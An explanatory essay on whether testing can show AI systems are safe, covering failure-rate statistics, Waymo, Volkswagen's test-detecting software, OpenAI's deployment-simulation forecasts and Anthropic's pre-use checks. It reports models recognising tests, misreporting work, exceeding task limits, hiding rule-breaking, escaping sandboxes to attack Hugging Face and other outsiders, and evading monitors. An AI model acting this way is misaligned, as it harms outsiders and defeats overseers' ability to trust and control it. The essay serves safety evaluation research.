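The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and the goal was a rate 100 times lower. To show that a car is at least as safe as those drivers, the assessor needs the following distances:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a fatality |
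|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

The rule of three gives 275 million miles. The first and third rows are from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two follow from the formula. The weakness is clearest in the last row, where an assessor who is already 95 per cent confident needs no road test. A strong prior belief can reduce the required testing by 200 million miles, but the safety claim then depends largely on that belief.

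Zhao and colleagues suggest grounding it in a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop without using machine learning. Engineers can check such a system by conventional means, then look at what share of systems checked the same way proved free of safety faults after long use. They could also use formal methods, mathematical proofs that a program or design meets its specification. On a NASA web page, Butler recommended them for life-critical systems because nobody can measure such low failure rates.

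A proof covers only what is in the specification, and the standpipe valves in Philadelphia could have met the fire code and still been inadequate for the fire crews. Nobody can write down most of the specification for a large neural network. Engineers can prove properties of the software around the model, such as that a program has no permission to send email. This kind of prior evidence is therefore strongest for simple components and weakest for the model itself.

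The conservative method also requires much more driving after a single fatality. An assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence would then need 3.9 billion miles to show a fatality rate below 4.12 per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely. However long a clean record grows, the conservative method can't support a claim of a rate lower than the original goal, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

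### What Waymo's fleet has shown

A large fleet collects evidence much faster than any test track. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average drivers would have had over that distance, a difference of 55. That implies about 58 expected crashes and about three that happened. Chance alone can't explain this gap, because the 95 per cent upper limit for a count of three is just under eight, less than a seventh of 58.

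Under the rule of three, 271 million miles is almost exactly enough to show that Waymo matches the 2013 human fatality rate, but only if nobody died. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle, whose driver fled. Waymo's comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death in the record, the upper limit is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. Showing parity would take about 435 million miles in total, with no further deaths. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

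The larger uncertainty in the injury figures comes from the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo bases that rate on police reports in the areas where it operates, plus an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison leaves out freeways, covers cities with almost no snow and can't adjust for the time of day. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking.

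An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, supports the general picture. It examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, though, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

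Under the rule of three, testers can rule out a given failure rate only after enough exposure for a system with that rate to fail three times on average. On public roads, those failures would be crashes involving people. A fleet can eventually show that a car is safer than a human driver, but not before it carries its first passengers.

### Tests that resemble use, and systems that stay the same

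These calculations are valid only if the tests have the same mix of conditions as real use. A limit based on 1,000 ordinary questions doesn't apply to an attacker, who will look for the one prompt in 1,000 that works. CrowdStrike's file checks had the same gap, because none of the earlier tests or releases included the condition that later crashed its customers' computers. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites. No amount of driving on city streets could have shown whether the cars were safe at freeway construction sites.

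The tests also have to be independent. Suppose a developer writes 100 questions, each in ten wordings. If a model always treats the ten wordings alike, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the upper limit is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. In its driverless-car example, a few failures in the record can let confidence eventually approach certainty, because a perfect record may only mean that the tests were all alike.

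Many short tests are a poor substitute for a long one. In September 2004, air traffic controllers in southern California lost voice contact with aircraft because a countdown timer in their software had reached zero. The backup system then failed within a minute of starting. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration knew about the timer bug and had ordered a restart every 30 days, but staff had not carried it out. A thousand copies of that system, each tested for a day, would have logged nearly three years of operation without any timer reaching zero.

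Finally, the system has to stay the same. The National Research Council also cites a study of American medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 that attributed 242 recalls to faulty software. In 192 of them, maintenance had introduced the defect after the original version was finished. Waymo's total goes back to 2019, so it combines records from many software versions. It is good evidence about the company's cars over those years but weaker evidence about the latest update, though an assessor may be able to count part of an old record with less weight.

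### Right once and right every time

AI developers usually report how often a model gets a question right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this leaves out. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers asked 18 models each question several times.

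The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4, when a group of variants counted only if a model got every variant right on repeated tries. The same models could solve every group when given several chances, so they had the ability but used it unreliably. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did with text.

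The researchers started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, which makes the exam harder than a random sample of easy questions, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also mentions significant progress on the exam over six months. But the gap between the two scores matters for anyone who relies on a model repeatedly. If a model is right on 97 per cent of steps and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54 per cent of the time.

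The right way to score a safety test depends on the risk being tested. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask many times and needs only one good answer, so a test of dangerous capability should count a model's best result over many tries. A test of refusals should count its worst result, because a safeguard has to hold every time. An average over single tries understates the danger in both cases.

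### Claims that testing can support

Whether testing is enough depends mainly on how rare a failure the claim allows:

| Claim | Clean tests needed | Can testing alone support it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model refuses at least 99 per cent of one kind of dangerous request | 300 | Yes |
| A type of valve opens on at least 999 of 1,000 demands | 3,000 | Yes, with enough valves or time |
| A filter misses fewer than one harmful answer in a million | 3 million | Only with automatic tests and a very good grader |
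| A driverless car is involved in no more deaths than an average driver | 275 million miles | Only in wide public use |
| Flight software fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | No |

Testing can establish the first two claims at any stage, even on a half-trained checkpoint, but the result applies only to that checkpoint and to the kinds of input in the test. At any stage, testing can also prove that a fault exists. One successful attack shows that a safeguard can fail, and one working set of instructions shows that a model has a dangerous ability.

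Claims that something will never happen, or that no attacker will find a way through, need evidence about how the system works. A developer can remove the dangerous ability, cut the model off from tools it doesn't need, or prove that a small program around it blocks certain actions. The developer can also add separate safeguards, so that several have to fail before anyone gets hurt. If the model and a filter each let through one dangerous request in 1,000, and their failures are independent, together they would let through one in a million. But a disguised request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too, so the developer has to test the two together. Even 3,000 tests without a failure would only support a limit of one in 1,000 on their combined failure rate.

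## Does a system behave in tests as it will in use?

A thousand tests without a failure put an upper limit on a system's failure rate only if the system behaves in those tests as it will in use. If it does, developers can find most of its common faults before acceptance, without exposing anyone to them. Otherwise, they learn mainly how the system behaves in tests. People who want a decisive test before acceptance therefore need tests that resemble use, and people who favour limited use doubt that anyone can build them.

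Tests can differ from use in their inputs, as CrowdStrike's file checks did, or in their environment, as Boeing's Starliner tests did by using a faulty emulator in place of the real controller. Testers can address both problems with better inputs and better simulators. But sometimes a system detects the test and behaves differently because of it, and then repeating the test gives the same misleading result.

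### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the full emission controls on only during the test. Every car sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a 2015 announcement from California's air regulator, CARB.

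EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the violations involved about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm health, and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times.

The laboratory measurements were accurate because the cars were clean during the test, so repeating it would only have produced more passes. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that regulators uncovered the software only after independent analysis. Even then, they did not find all of it at once. In November 2015 EPA accused the company of using the software in 3.0-litre cars from model years 2014 to 2016, and 17 days later Volkswagen officials told the agency that all its American 3.0-litre diesels had contained it since 2009. By then EPA had added screening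 for such software to its routine oversight.

Volkswagen installed its software on purpose, but an AI model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever scores well and many training tasks look like tests. An inspector also cannot search the model's weights for the lines of code responsible.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test resemble use is to build it out of past use. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this. The method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

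1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Have a grading model check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
4. Use the share of bad replies as a forecast of how often users will get them after release.
5. After release, run the same checks on real replies and compare.

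The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and took conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations from business customers, from the coding tool Codex and with attached files. They tracked 11 categories of harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

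The researchers ran the analysis for the three older models after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts that OpenAI already used in its launch decisions. The set consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and it covers nine kinds of harmful content. Over three releases, the real rate of a given kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they gave a rate of zero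 for every model and so could not show a change. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, though the simulation got all four right.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's estimated rates were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, the estimate would typically be 15 or about 7.

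A much simpler forecast did about as well. It assumes that each misbehaviour will be exactly as common in the new model as in the last one. To compare the two, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate p against the number of bad replies K among N real ones:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The loss is smallest when p equals the real rate, K/N, and it rises steeply when someone forecasts a tiny rate for something that turns out to be common. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had a smaller loss in 11 of the 20 categories than the guess that nothing would change, but its average loss across all 20 was slightly larger.

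These are some of the individual results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
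| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best result is in the first row. It correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple, whereas a forecast of no change can never warn of an increase.

The overall comparison depended on the fourth row, fabricated facts. Without it, the simulation would have had the smaller average loss. The researchers first entered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 by mistake, which made the simulation look better, and corrected it after seeing the outcomes. A result that depends on one category could easily reverse at the next release.

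The count of 12 out of 13 also makes the method look better than it is in one respect, because it covers only behaviours whose real rate changed a lot. Before release, a developer sees only the forecasts and doesn't know which behaviours those will be. For GPT-5.4, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of the eight got the direction of change right. The other three would have wrongly reassured a developer who relied on them, because they predicted that harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become rarer, and all three became more common. For their own count, Williams and colleagues compared one simulated rate with another, which cancels some of the simulator's constant errors.

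### Where the errors came from

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have revealed it before that release.

To find out why the forecasts went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in real users' conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared these replies with those GPT-5.4 had written in the older GPT-5.2 conversations, which isolated the effect of out-of-date inputs.

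The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main fault was a mismatch between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind the live product, which they say they have since corrected. That is encouraging, because engineers can fix their own software more easily than they can predict what people will type. But they still have to show that the corrected version works on a new release.

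Tools are harder to reproduce in a test. An AI agent working on code may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would risk the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past responses from similar tools and a read-only version of the network. A judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without this help, the figure was 11.6 per cent. A more capable model might still notice differences that the judge missed.

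### Failures too rare or too new to appear

A representative sample contains few rare events. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service handling a billion messages a day, a fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day.

The limit is higher for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of yet. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 real replies. On that assumption, they could rule out new types more common than about 1 in 35,000, and they found none in GPT-5.4. Their main evidence that the audit works is that it detected calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

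Testers can find rarer faults by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns weapons. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 1,000 of these, but a tester could collect 100,000 of them, measure how often the model fails and divide by 1,000 to get the rate of these failures across all use. This only works for dangers the tester knows where to look for. The hard prompts have the same limitation, but developers still need them to test how a model copes with attackers.

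Old conversations also can't show what people will do with new abilities, and the first product of its kind has no old conversations. The main study regenerated only one reply per conversation, so it would probably have missed the workarounds that OpenAI's long-running model built up over many steps.

### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the study. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free use of ChatGPT's models.

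Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is surprisingly good, given that the conversations are two or three years old and 3 per cent of them consist of a single greeting. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the rest. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. Hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse overall, but much worse when the behaviour was a model concealing its uncertainty.

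Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies. For 11 of these models, they could compare the ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Artificial tests may therefore be better at ranking models than their lack of realism suggests. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that the rankings may agree because common faults such as overconfidence determine both, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about rare and serious faults.

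### How often models recognise a test

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a transcript looks like a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or trying to read its internal activity. The figures depend heavily on which method they use.

| Model and measure | In tests | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked whether a transcript is a test | 99 to 100% | 5.4% |
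| GPT-5.2, reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2 to 26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, objects to being tested or refuses to answer | About 13% | Not measured |
| Claude Mythos Preview, internal signs, by conversation | About 29% | Not measured |
| Claude Mythos Preview, any sign, by single reply | 7.6% | 0.3% |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from Williams and colleagues, who also applied these measures to their simulated conversations. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1 per cent of them to be tests, almost the same share as for real use. This is strong evidence that replayed conversations don't look artificial to the model. The figures also show that a model can recognise a test without thinking about it. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every problem from a mathematics competition as a test, but while solving them it never mentioned that anyone might be checking its alignment.

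The September 2025 figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. The next month, Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which included scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail or murder. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour because the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests.

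Anthropic used a tool that translates Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity into text. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, while the translated activity described a safety evaluation. Such readings are uncertain because Anthropic could not classify 9.4 per cent of replies either way, and a second method of reading the activity agreed only weakly with the first.

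The latest models seem to recognise tests more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November 2026, the outputs of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

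### What 29 per cent implies

A figure for evaluation awareness measures how often a model may have recognised a test, but not how much this changed its behaviour. Volkswagen's cars detected the official test, and their emissions on the road were up to 40 times the limit. But a model could also recognise every test without changing its behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test conversations and shows awareness of being tested in 290, and that this awareness always prevents misbehaviour. The ten failures then all come from the other 710 conversations. If awareness is equally likely in every kind of test, the true rate of misbehaviour is 1.4 per cent rather than 1 per cent. If the model would have misbehaved in all 290 conversations had it thought them real, the true rate is 30 per cent. We can't tell from the awareness figure alone which is closer to the truth. Anthropic found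 that awareness was especially common in tests of self-preservation and in those that gave the model a lot of autonomy in high-stakes situations. A misleading result would matter most in these tests, although the model's scores on them were not obviously different from its scores on others.

To estimate the effect, Anthropic damped the internal signals associated with recognising a test and reran its tests on an early version of Mythos Preview. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped with more harmful requests, while deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without the damping. This makes the 30 per cent case in the example look unlikely for that model. The result does not rule out a large effect in rare situations, and the damping may not have removed all of the model's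 awareness of being tested.

The effect may have a harmless cause. Transformer reports that when Anthropic saw something similar in Sonnet 4.5, it suspected that recognising a test simply reminded the model of its ethical principles. But a model that needs such a reminder may not get one in real use. Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model treats the scenario as fiction and plays along.

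A perfect score is especially hard to interpret. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model faces a difficult or impossible task that may lead it to go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have become better at recognising a test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh the result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

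### Forecasts that anyone can check

Developers can best settle how well tests predict use by publishing forecasts before release and checking them afterwards. OpenAI has come close to doing this with its forecasts of 6 March, which preceded GPT-5.4's release. They scored better than the hard prompts in seven of nine categories and better than the no-change guess in 11 of 20, but neither overall difference was statistically significant.

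A stronger trial would cover several releases from more than one company, including agents that work for hours with live tools. An outside body would hold the forecasts and grading instructions before each release, and the developer would report the results for every category, including those where the forecast was badly wrong. The trial should also compare the forecasts with a simple prediction that nothing will change. If the forecasts repeatedly predicted sharp rises that then occurred, developers would learn much less about common faults from a limited release, but if they kept missing such rises, the case for a limited release would be stronger.

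Developers could learn more about evaluation awareness by giving a model the same task twice, once as an ordinary test and once inside a replayed real session. If the model misbehaved more often in the replay, the difference would directly measure how much the ordinary test understates its misbehavior. Developers should also repeat the damping experiment on the version they intend to release.

Even in a well-run trial, a developer who sees an alarming forecast may cancel the release, and then nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. The published record would contain mostly reassuring forecasts, which are also the ones that do the most harm when they are wrong. If the fault is common but not dangerous, the developer could check the forecast with a small group of volunteers. If the forecast was 200 bad replies per 100,000, the first 5,000 replies should contain about ten bad ones.

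## Does the danger begin before release?

Forecasts made shortly before a release can protect the people who use the model afterwards, but they come too late for anyone the model could harm during training and testing. If there are such people, the first safety check has to come earlier.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that the danger can begin before release. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted its own earlier work among the efforts that had focused too much on the moment of release. It contrasts AI models with ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials of medical devices before anyone buys them, which works because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it. Before release, a thief might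 steal its weights, an employee might secretly misuse it, or the model might pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company.

These dangers begin at different times:

| Danger | When exposure begins |
|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | When the weights exist and are worth stealing |
| Misuse by staff | When staff get access to the model |
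| Harmful actions by the model itself | When the model can run code or reach other systems, possibly during training |

A company can stop the misuse and the harmful actions by switching the model off. METR points out that this doesn't prevent theft, because a trained model is worth stealing even when nobody is using it. A safety test doesn't prevent theft either, and although it can show how much security the weights need, the company should know that before training produces them. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. It also wants them to monitor internal use and wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. At a minimum, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before their staff use a model widely.

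METR still wants developers to test models before release. It concedes in footnotes that this testing prevents many harms, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks or knowledge of weapons of mass destruction spreading widely, and that it is probably necessary for responsible development. METR and defenders of the final test can agree that a model needs a thorough check before release, but they disagree about whether that check can safely be the first.

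The worry about sabotage has become more concrete since METR wrote. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A model writing that much of the code could hide an inconvenient result or mislead researchers. They would find this hard to notice, because nobody knows the right answer to a research question beforehand. The article also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping the company's constraints.

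In late 2025, companies still had no common safety practice for internal use. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether outside safety tests had come before or after broad internal use. One company said before, another said after, and a third said it had completed the outside tests of scheming, cyberattack skills and situational awareness (roughly, what a model knows about its own circumstances) before. The companies' rules also differed. One had no formal risk management for internal use, while another required the same effort as for a public release. The companies were describing their own conduct, so their answers may be flattering.

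### Anthropic's 24-hour check

Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready, including in coding tools that let the model take actions on a computer. Because Mythos Preview's abilities had grown so much in training, the company kept the first usable version out of those tools for 24 hours and gave only a small group access. This was meant to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its own systems.

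Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran roughly a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

- an automated audit of the model's behaviour, with one variant that suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test;
- checks for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities;
- tests of how well the model could evade safeguards, and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down;
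- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had given to coding agents;
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in training;
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys.

Anthropic found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of acting on it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also tended to misrepresent its work, such as by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting proofs it knew to be wrong. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the findings, and staff got access to the model on 24 February 2026.

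The most concerning behaviour appeared only in the monitored use that followed. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. Another version published internal technical material against the user's wishes. In rare cases, a model broke a rule, apparently knowingly, and tried to hide this. Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were recklessly trying to finish their tasks and had no hidden goal.

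Anthropic gives three reasons why the check missed this behaviour. First, its automated auditor can't easily simulate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that testers need a large number of sessions to see them. Second, the company gave only a few people access to the model, which limited the variety of situations it encountered. Third, the team had only a day, which encouraged it to concentrate on the most blatant failures.

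According to Anthropic, the cases of concealed rule-breaking made up less than 1 in 100,000 interactions. If the rate were 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 interactions, by the rule of three, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Anthropic's whole assessment of Mythos Preview, which continued throughout post-training, generated tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. Targeted tests should provoke bad behaviour more often than ordinary work does, so testers may need fewer interactions than this calculation suggests. Still, a second day of the same tests would probably not have helped much.

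The check may also have tested the model on the wrong kind of work. On tests that isolate a model's tendencies, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used seemed safer than Claude Opus 4.6. The company attributes the new risk mainly to the model's greater ability and the new uses it made possible. A replay of a week of old requests would include few of these uses, because staff had written the requests for weaker models.

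Anthropic thinks the check was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models. It wants to rehearse the tests on an earlier version first and run more of them inside the tools its staff use. A one-day check can probably catch a model that readily tries to steal its own weights, and it makes sense to rule out that danger before giving the model wider access. But Anthropic learned little from the check about the rarer faults that staff later encountered.

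### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, a safety test harmed an outside company. OpenAI was measuring the cyberattack skills of several models, which were running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was a research model for internal use only.

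METR's independent investigation found that the Hugging Face hacking incident was much larger than people had believed. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked the company directly over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. Hugging Face held the answers to the test, according to Transformer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

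METR had asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, and OpenAI was running such a test when the harm occurred. Testers learn the most about a dangerous ability when safeguards don't restrict the model, but the test is then more dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor likewise exploded during a safety test. Testers therefore need to check that the test environment is isolated before they put a model in it.

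SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes four similar incidents, in which Anthropic's Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. In each case, a set-up mistake had left the internet accessible, although the models had been told it was not. The earliest incident involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it only in September. The model had accidentally made its exercise impossible to complete, and it tried and failed eight times to quit. It then attacked an outsider's computer, apparently believing that this was part of the exercise. The model was partly to blame, since it hardly considered that the computer might belong to someone else, but the testers could have prevented the attack by checking that the exercise was cut off from the internet.

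In October, Anthropic reported a wider set of cases, which it considers much less serious. Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. This happened mostly because the models worked around a restriction when they couldn't finish a task. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder on 18 July. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". The company believes the real-world impact of all these cases was minimal, but it has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

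The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released the year before. A released model can also do new harm when testers give it a new task or new access, so its release date is a poor guide to when someone needs to check a test environment.

After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* explains that OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect the behaviour within 15 minutes, but that did not stop the run. The training had also correctly penalised the behaviour, but the model did it anyway.

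These incidents are good evidence that models can affect outsiders during development. They provide much less evidence about METR's other two dangers, because no incident involved stolen weights or an employee with bad intentions. A company could isolate its models perfectly during training and still have weak protection against spies.

### OpenAI's three stages

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provided for capability tests both during development and before release. But it required additional safeguards during development only for models that had reached "Critical" capability, its highest danger level, or were forecast to reach it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had no such model. Later, on 7 August 2026, it determined that its model Astra might have critical cyberattack skills. OpenAI now considers its original framework, which it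 wrote largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers of the most advanced models should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls that a goal it is working towards, because more capable models bring new and complex behaviour that is hard to foresee.

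OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the new system, gives more detail on the checks:

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on | Checks before the stage |
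|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Continual attempts by its strongest models to break the isolation |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests for known failures, replays of staff coding sessions, tests of how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour |
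| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and later investigation | More safety tests, automated attacks, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside tests for the most capable models |

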